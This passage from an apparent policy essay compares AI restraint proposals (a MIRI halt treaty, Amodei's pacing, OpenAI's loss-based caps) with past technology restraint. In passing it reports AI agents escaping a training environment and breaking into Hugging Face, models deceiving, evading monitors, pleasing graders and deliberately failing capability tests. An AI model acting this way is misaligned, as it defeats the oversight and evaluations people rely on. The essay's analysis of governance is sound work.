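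As far as anyone knows, everybody complied with the 1974 call to pause certain recombinant DNA experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The American government turned these precautions into formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

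The pause was short, few laboratories could do the experiments, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. In the United States, most of the researchers also depended on government grants. Many participants remember Asilomar as a model of responsibility, but the historian Susan Wright argues that the organisers defined the problem narrowly, as one of laboratory safety, partly to avoid outside regulation. They left biological warfare off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was building a secret weapons programme that would use the same techniques.

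In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in the journal *Science* asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop mirror bacteria. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might fail too. The scientists warned of fatal infections in people, animals and plants across much of the world. Some of them had previously worked towards creating mirror life.

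Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the group thought it would take at least a decade. Researchers would lose little by abstaining, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules, including possible drugs, without a living cell. Scientists still disagree about which steps towards a mirror cell should be off limits. Restraint will be harder to maintain if the remaining steps become cheap enough for a single careless laboratory to carry out.

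### How AI compares

These technologies differ in ways that affect how easily people can hold them back:

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | Mirror bacteria | Very capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities easy to spot | Mostly | No | No | No | Only large data centres |
| Scarce ingredients | Plutonium, enriched uranium | Few | Few | Some custom-made molecules | Advanced chips |
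| Who can make it | Few states | Many states | Few laboratories | Nobody yet | A few leaders, more followers |
| Commercial value | High for power, none for bombs | None | Small at the time | Little | Enormous |
| Danger to the maker | Mainly retaliation | Accidents, retaliation | Possible accidents | Very high | High if misaligned |

Training a frontier model is the part of AI that most resembles making a nuclear bomb. It takes many advanced chips, which few companies can manufacture, in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Most proposals for verifying limits on AI start with training. But the planners of 1946 thought uranium was scarce, and by the 1950s, Summerscales notes, prospectors had found so much that controlling the mines was no longer workable. Better algorithms could make controls on chips unworkable too.

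A finished model is more like a germ than like plutonium, because one stolen copy is enough to make more. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and check the amount against a country's records, but they can't be sure that a company has deleted every copy of a model.

Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences that make AI harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies lead AI development, and businesses already use AI throughout the economy. The danger of AI accidents is also harder to see than the danger of nuclear weapons, which have destroyed two cities. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate, but there is no obvious point where more AI capability stops being useful. Rivals might therefore struggle to agree on how much capability is enough.

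Any agreement must also seem fair to whoever is behind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a study of the Baruch Plan which concludes that rivals will not accept a proposal that locks in one country's lead. China would probably see Forethought's American-led project as locking in an American lead.

The comparison with mirror bacteria is more hopeful. Nobody claims to need mirror bacteria as a defence against other people's mirror bacteria, whereas in 1946 opponents of international control said that the United States needed its bombs to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. Believing that a dangerous technology is needed therefore makes restraint harder, whether or not the belief is true. If governments came to think that a superintelligence would probably turn on whoever built it, they would have much the same reason to abstain as the biologists have, but many now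 see AI mainly as a source of wealth and military strength.

### Drawing conclusions from five cases

Five cases can show that an outcome is possible, such as rivals cooperating to limit a weapon or a government breaking a treaty for nearly two decades, but not how likely it is. If we count the two cases of scientific restraint as successes and the other three as failures, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 5 to 85 per cent, even if the five were a random sample of technologies like AI. They aren't a random sample, because people remember dramatic failures and celebrated successes, and few historians study weapons that nobody tried to build.

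Counting outcomes also hides the role of luck. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the events of 1946 are in some ways a single observation, which one large shock could have changed. They cite a historian's speculation that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in late 1945. They recommend studying how officials reasoned and reacted rather than relying on the final result.

The record also overstates compliance, because undetected violations are counted as compliance. In 1985 a careful scholar could have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, while thousands of people at the Soviet organization Biopreparat were violating it.

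## Proposals to slow, cap or halt the growth of AI capability

An agreement to restrain AI would also have to cope with undetected cheating, and how easily people could cheat depends on what the agreement limits. By December 2026 there were three main proposals. Four researchers at MIRI had drafted a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted pacing, in which developers slow down and use the extra time for safety work. OpenAI wanted caps on capability that developers could exceed only after showing their safeguards were good enough.

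| | Halt | Pacing | Caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Computation used in training, unmonitored chips, some research | How fast AI improves | How capable AI may become before safeguards catch up |
| Who checks | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Outside evaluators working inside each company, then governments | OpenAI doesn't say |
| What ends it | Strong evidence that people can align superintelligence and prevent its misuse | No set end, since development continues at a safer speed | Proof of adequate safeguards lifts each cap, and a higher one replaces it |

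A halt would make the spread claim false for as long as it lasted. A cap would do the same if it were set below the level at which AI can cause a catastrophe, but nobody knows where that level is. Pacing gives people more time to make a powerful AI safe, or to build defences that don't need one, but it doesn't by itself make any of the three claims false.

### A treaty to halt training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft of November 2025, assumes that a halt in one country would achieve little. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The two governments would therefore lead a coalition, run its Executive Council and press every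 other country to comply.

The central limit is on the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the coalition would have to approve and monitor the training.
- Below 10²², developers would need no permission.

People could keep using existing models, but the limit on new ones is strict. Nobody could legally repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, because it took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

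Inspectors could enforce this because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip did 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about four years to do 10²⁴ operations.

The coalition would first have to find the chips that already exist, using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers, surprise inspections and espionage. Inspectors would then need physical access to the chips to check whether their owners were running an existing model or training a new one. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do much of this monitoring, but they are not ready.

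Limits on hardware would not be enough for long, because algorithms improve. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that first needed 10²⁴ operations would need about 1.2 × 10²² four years later, which those 16 unmonitored chips could do in 18 days. Some inventions cause sudden drops. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

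The draft would therefore also ban research towards more capable general AI, and research that would make the monitoring easier to evade. It would allow specialised work, such as research on self-driving cars. The MIRI researchers think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work, few enough for governments to interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs they approve, since a new method would suggest that somebody had done banned research.

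The draft is probably weakest on research into algorithms. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, and algorithm research would be easier to hide because it needs no anthrax or factory. Small experiments could run on the chips that people would be allowed to keep at home.

The coalition would start by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking machines to countries that refused to join, then turn to diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt a dangerous project by other means, which in practice could include the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe.

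The halt might last decades. Conditions for ending it could include a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring. The MIRI researchers admit that the agreement would delay benefits, give up the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors, and create new powers that governments could abuse. They also admit it has too little political support today, and suggest reaching it in stages, starting with measures to build trust.

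### Why Anthropic's chief executive wanted to slow down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a "middle way". Amodei argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic had therefore tried to build AI carefully and succeed commercially, hoping that competitors would copy its precautions. By September 2026, Amodei thought that precautions without a slower pace were no longer enough.

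He gave two reasons. One was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better aligned, could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

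Amodei saw little sense in a slowdown when people called for one in 2023, because the models of that time could barely act in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous agents would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers now have models that deceive, cheat and break into computers, and he thinks studying them for even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom's analysis of delay rests on a similar assumption.

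### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best outside evidence on the speed of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data, including results from unreleased models. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one score.

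Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and found no clear obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

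If AI really has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have multiplied researchers' work by much more than two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves through better methods and more computing power. Suppose each normally contributes 1 unit of progress a year. If computing power still contributes 1, total progress doubles from 2 to 4 only if methods contribute 3. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, so that progress on methods is proportional to the square root of each, tripling that progress with the same computing power takes nine times as much work.

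Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner. Her model is rough, but it fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put the figure at about 12. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. She concludes that Anthropic has apparently crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company had told investors it "may imminently meet".

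The assessment also shows that pacing could be a modest measure. If Anthropic is moving twice as fast as it did before October 2025, halving its speed would only return it to its earlier pace, which already worried many people.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps, which need not happen in order. Each company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so that they could watch how it trains models as well as test the finished ones. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some such agreements could be illegal. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

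Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, turns this into five principles for American legislation:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders must test the models and audit the developers.
3. Evaluators must work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. Developers must pace the growth of capability at the frontier.

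Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September without waiting for competitors, and had begun working with the evaluators by November. He says the company has also taken other first steps towards the five principles, which it hopes to formalise.

Amodei still opposes a halt, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, and insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping controls on chip exports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei backs three bills on chips and believes the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz supports the bills but objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence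 to set a good example, which encourages others to race too.

### Caps based on perplexity

Regulators can enforce a cap only if they can measure what it limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose it gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that actually came next. Their geometric mean is the cube root of their product, 1/64, which is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of this mean, so here it is 4, meaning the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which here is ln 4, or about 1.39.

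OpenAI tested its models on some of its own code that it had kept out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to choosing among about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 equally likely tokens. Small differences in loss can therefore accompany large differences in ability.

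Tests of hacking or biology can miss abilities that nobody thought to test, whereas a fall in loss has tended to come with new abilities of many kinds. Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

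There may be little time to agree on a slowdown, cap or halt. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the change is an artefact of the measurement, but doubts that it is.

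On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, set out the policy that such a measure would serve. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they propose that limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people should loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reasoning that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. A director who accepted this argument would have a reason to hold back a protective superintelligence even after the alignment problem was solved.

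Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

### Models that loss ranks wrongly

Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and explained why they would make a poor limit by themselves. He considers loss an excellent research tool, but it measures a model only after pretraining, when the model has learned to predict text. It doesn't capture the later reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to write programs, solve scientific problems and act as an agent.

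These are some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). A higher index means a more capable model:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

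Kaplan also thinks that developers could manipulate the figure by changing how they train a model or format the test. A cap on loss would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Højmark and colleagues' experiments on models that learn to please their grader support this concern. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Anthropic also warns that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

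Comparing different companies' models is also difficult, because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single token and has a perplexity of 16, while the other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of 1/4, and has a perplexity of 4, although its prediction is no better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove this problem, but the companies would have to keep the text out of their training data.

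These are strong objections to a cap on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would add a model's ability to evade monitoring, how much AI is speeding up AI research, and the model's overall ability after all its training, including reinforcement learning. But a model that recognises a test of its abilities can fail it deliberately, which weakens these extra measures.

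Deciding where to set the limit is harder. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A cap at a loss of 0.70 would be precise, but dangerous abilities might appear before a model reaches it, or only at a much lower loss.

### OpenAI's pause

According to Constantin, OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. Altman and Brockman say the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and they cite that cost to argue for shared rules that would stop cautious companies from falling behind.

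The pause shows that a leading developer can stop for safety without a law or a promise from its rivals. But it came after a failure, and OpenAI appears to have decided for itself when to resume. The company launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it kept its place among the leaders despite the pause. Pausing for long enough to lose that place would be much harder.

### If rivals do not join

If the leading companies slow down while a rival keeps its usual speed, the extra time they gain for safety work before losing their lead equals the lead itself, however much they slow down. Suppose the rival is six months behind. If the leaders go at half speed, the rival catches up after a year, in which the leaders have made six months' progress, so they have gained six months. If they go at three-quarters speed, the rival catches up after two years, in which they have made eighteen months' progress,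 so they again gain six months.

The leaders would need a longer lead, or cooperation from their rivals, to gain the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Controls on chip exports might lengthen the lead, and rivals who learn by copying the leaders would slow down when the leaders do. But the Chinese government may be less willing to accept limits if it sees the controls as a way to keep China behind, as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. The MIRI draft addresses this by giving China an equal role, even though the United States would lose its lead. A cap has some of the same advantage, because companies that are behind can keep improving until they reach it.

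### Fixed limits and secret projects

Any limit on computation becomes less effective as methods improve, and this has already begun. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and often far fewer. A rule that applied only above 10²⁶ would not have covered them. The MIRI draft's limit is a hundred times lower, but it too would have to be lowered regularly or accompanied by a successful ban on research. Caps on capability avoid this problem because they apply to what a model can do, however its developer achieved it.

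A company could pass a cap without the public noticing, even if it had no hidden data centre. 机器之心 counts three internal models in Anthropic's figures, from August, September and November, that the company had not released. The November model was considerably more capable than anything Anthropic sold. Embedded evaluators could notice such a model, but only in companies that let them in.

The longer everyone else obeys a halt, the further ahead a secret project can get. The MIRI researchers recognise that governments might one day have to either let a secret project build superintelligence or abandon the agreement and build it themselves. Governments would then face the director's dilemma.

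### Who should set the limits

A company that sets its own limit has a reason to set it just above the capability of its next model. By Constantin's account, OpenAI has left open who would check its proposed caps. Anthropic let METR investigate, but Anthropic could redact the results, and the public had to accept METR's main conclusions without seeing most of the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and thinks Congress should demand the full report.

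OpenAI said in 2023 that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that it didn't know how to design a process for this. Amodei and Altman both now ask for rules that bind the whole industry. Voluntary steps are useful in the meantime, partly because regulators will need the measurements and evaluators that companies are trying out. But a company under pressure from investors can withdraw a voluntary promise.

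### The cost of delay

All three proposals would delay some benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, many people would die because of a one-year slowdown, and far more would die because of a halt lasting decades. The halt would let people keep today's AI and develop specialised medical tools, which would preserve part of the benefit.

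The models of Binder and Bostrom show that how much delay is worth accepting depends on the chance of catastrophe and how quickly research reduces that chance. A halt makes sense mainly to someone who thinks the danger is large and alignment will take a long time. Someone who expects studying today's AI systems to improve alignment quickly would prefer pacing.

### Whether enforcement needs a powerful AI

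Restraint offers a way out of the dilemma only if people can find and stop secret projects without a powerful AI. The methods in the MIRI draft don't need one. Inspectors can count chips, customs officers can stop shipments, and satellites can spot large data centres.

This depends on starting early. The MIRI researchers want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would also have to control who runs it, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. If methods kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. Governments would then have to watch almost everybody, as in Bostrom's vulnerable world, and would be tempted to use a powerful AI to do it. Without the draft's ban on research, the argument that preventing catastrophe requires a powerful AI would therefore return. The ban is also the hardest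 part of the draft to enforce.

Pacing and caps probably need AI sooner, because people can't read everything that millions of agents write. But the monitoring AI can be weaker than the models it watches, at least while those models write their reasoning in a form it can follow. Pachocki's proposed milestone is a sign that OpenAI doesn't expect this to last.

### Where governments stand

No government had adopted a halt, a binding speed limit or a cap by early December 2026. Altman said in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz that companies in the United States had agreed under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to establish safety standards and best practices. Amodei says the accord also supports embedded evaluators.

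Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in Congress, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to Amodei's principles. It would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If AI progressed at twice its earlier pace, it would advance as much in those 18 months as it once did in three years.

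The United States and China have moved towards talking about AI incidents, but not towards limiting capability. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes American steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting such incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The MIRI draft would require both governments to open their data centres to each other's inspectors.

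Britain has proposed a "Manchester Compact", which it will promote while leading the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The prime minister's office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These measures could support any of the three proposals, but none of them limits capability.

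### What the public wants

Americans seem to favour slower AI development. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. Someone who says it is too fast may not necessarily support any particular law or be willing to wait longer for new medicines.

In 2023, YouGov told Americans that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", and 69 per cent supported it. YouGov mentioned prominent supporters of a pause but no opponents, which probably raised the figure. The pause would also have lasted only six months, while a halt like MIRI's could last for decades.
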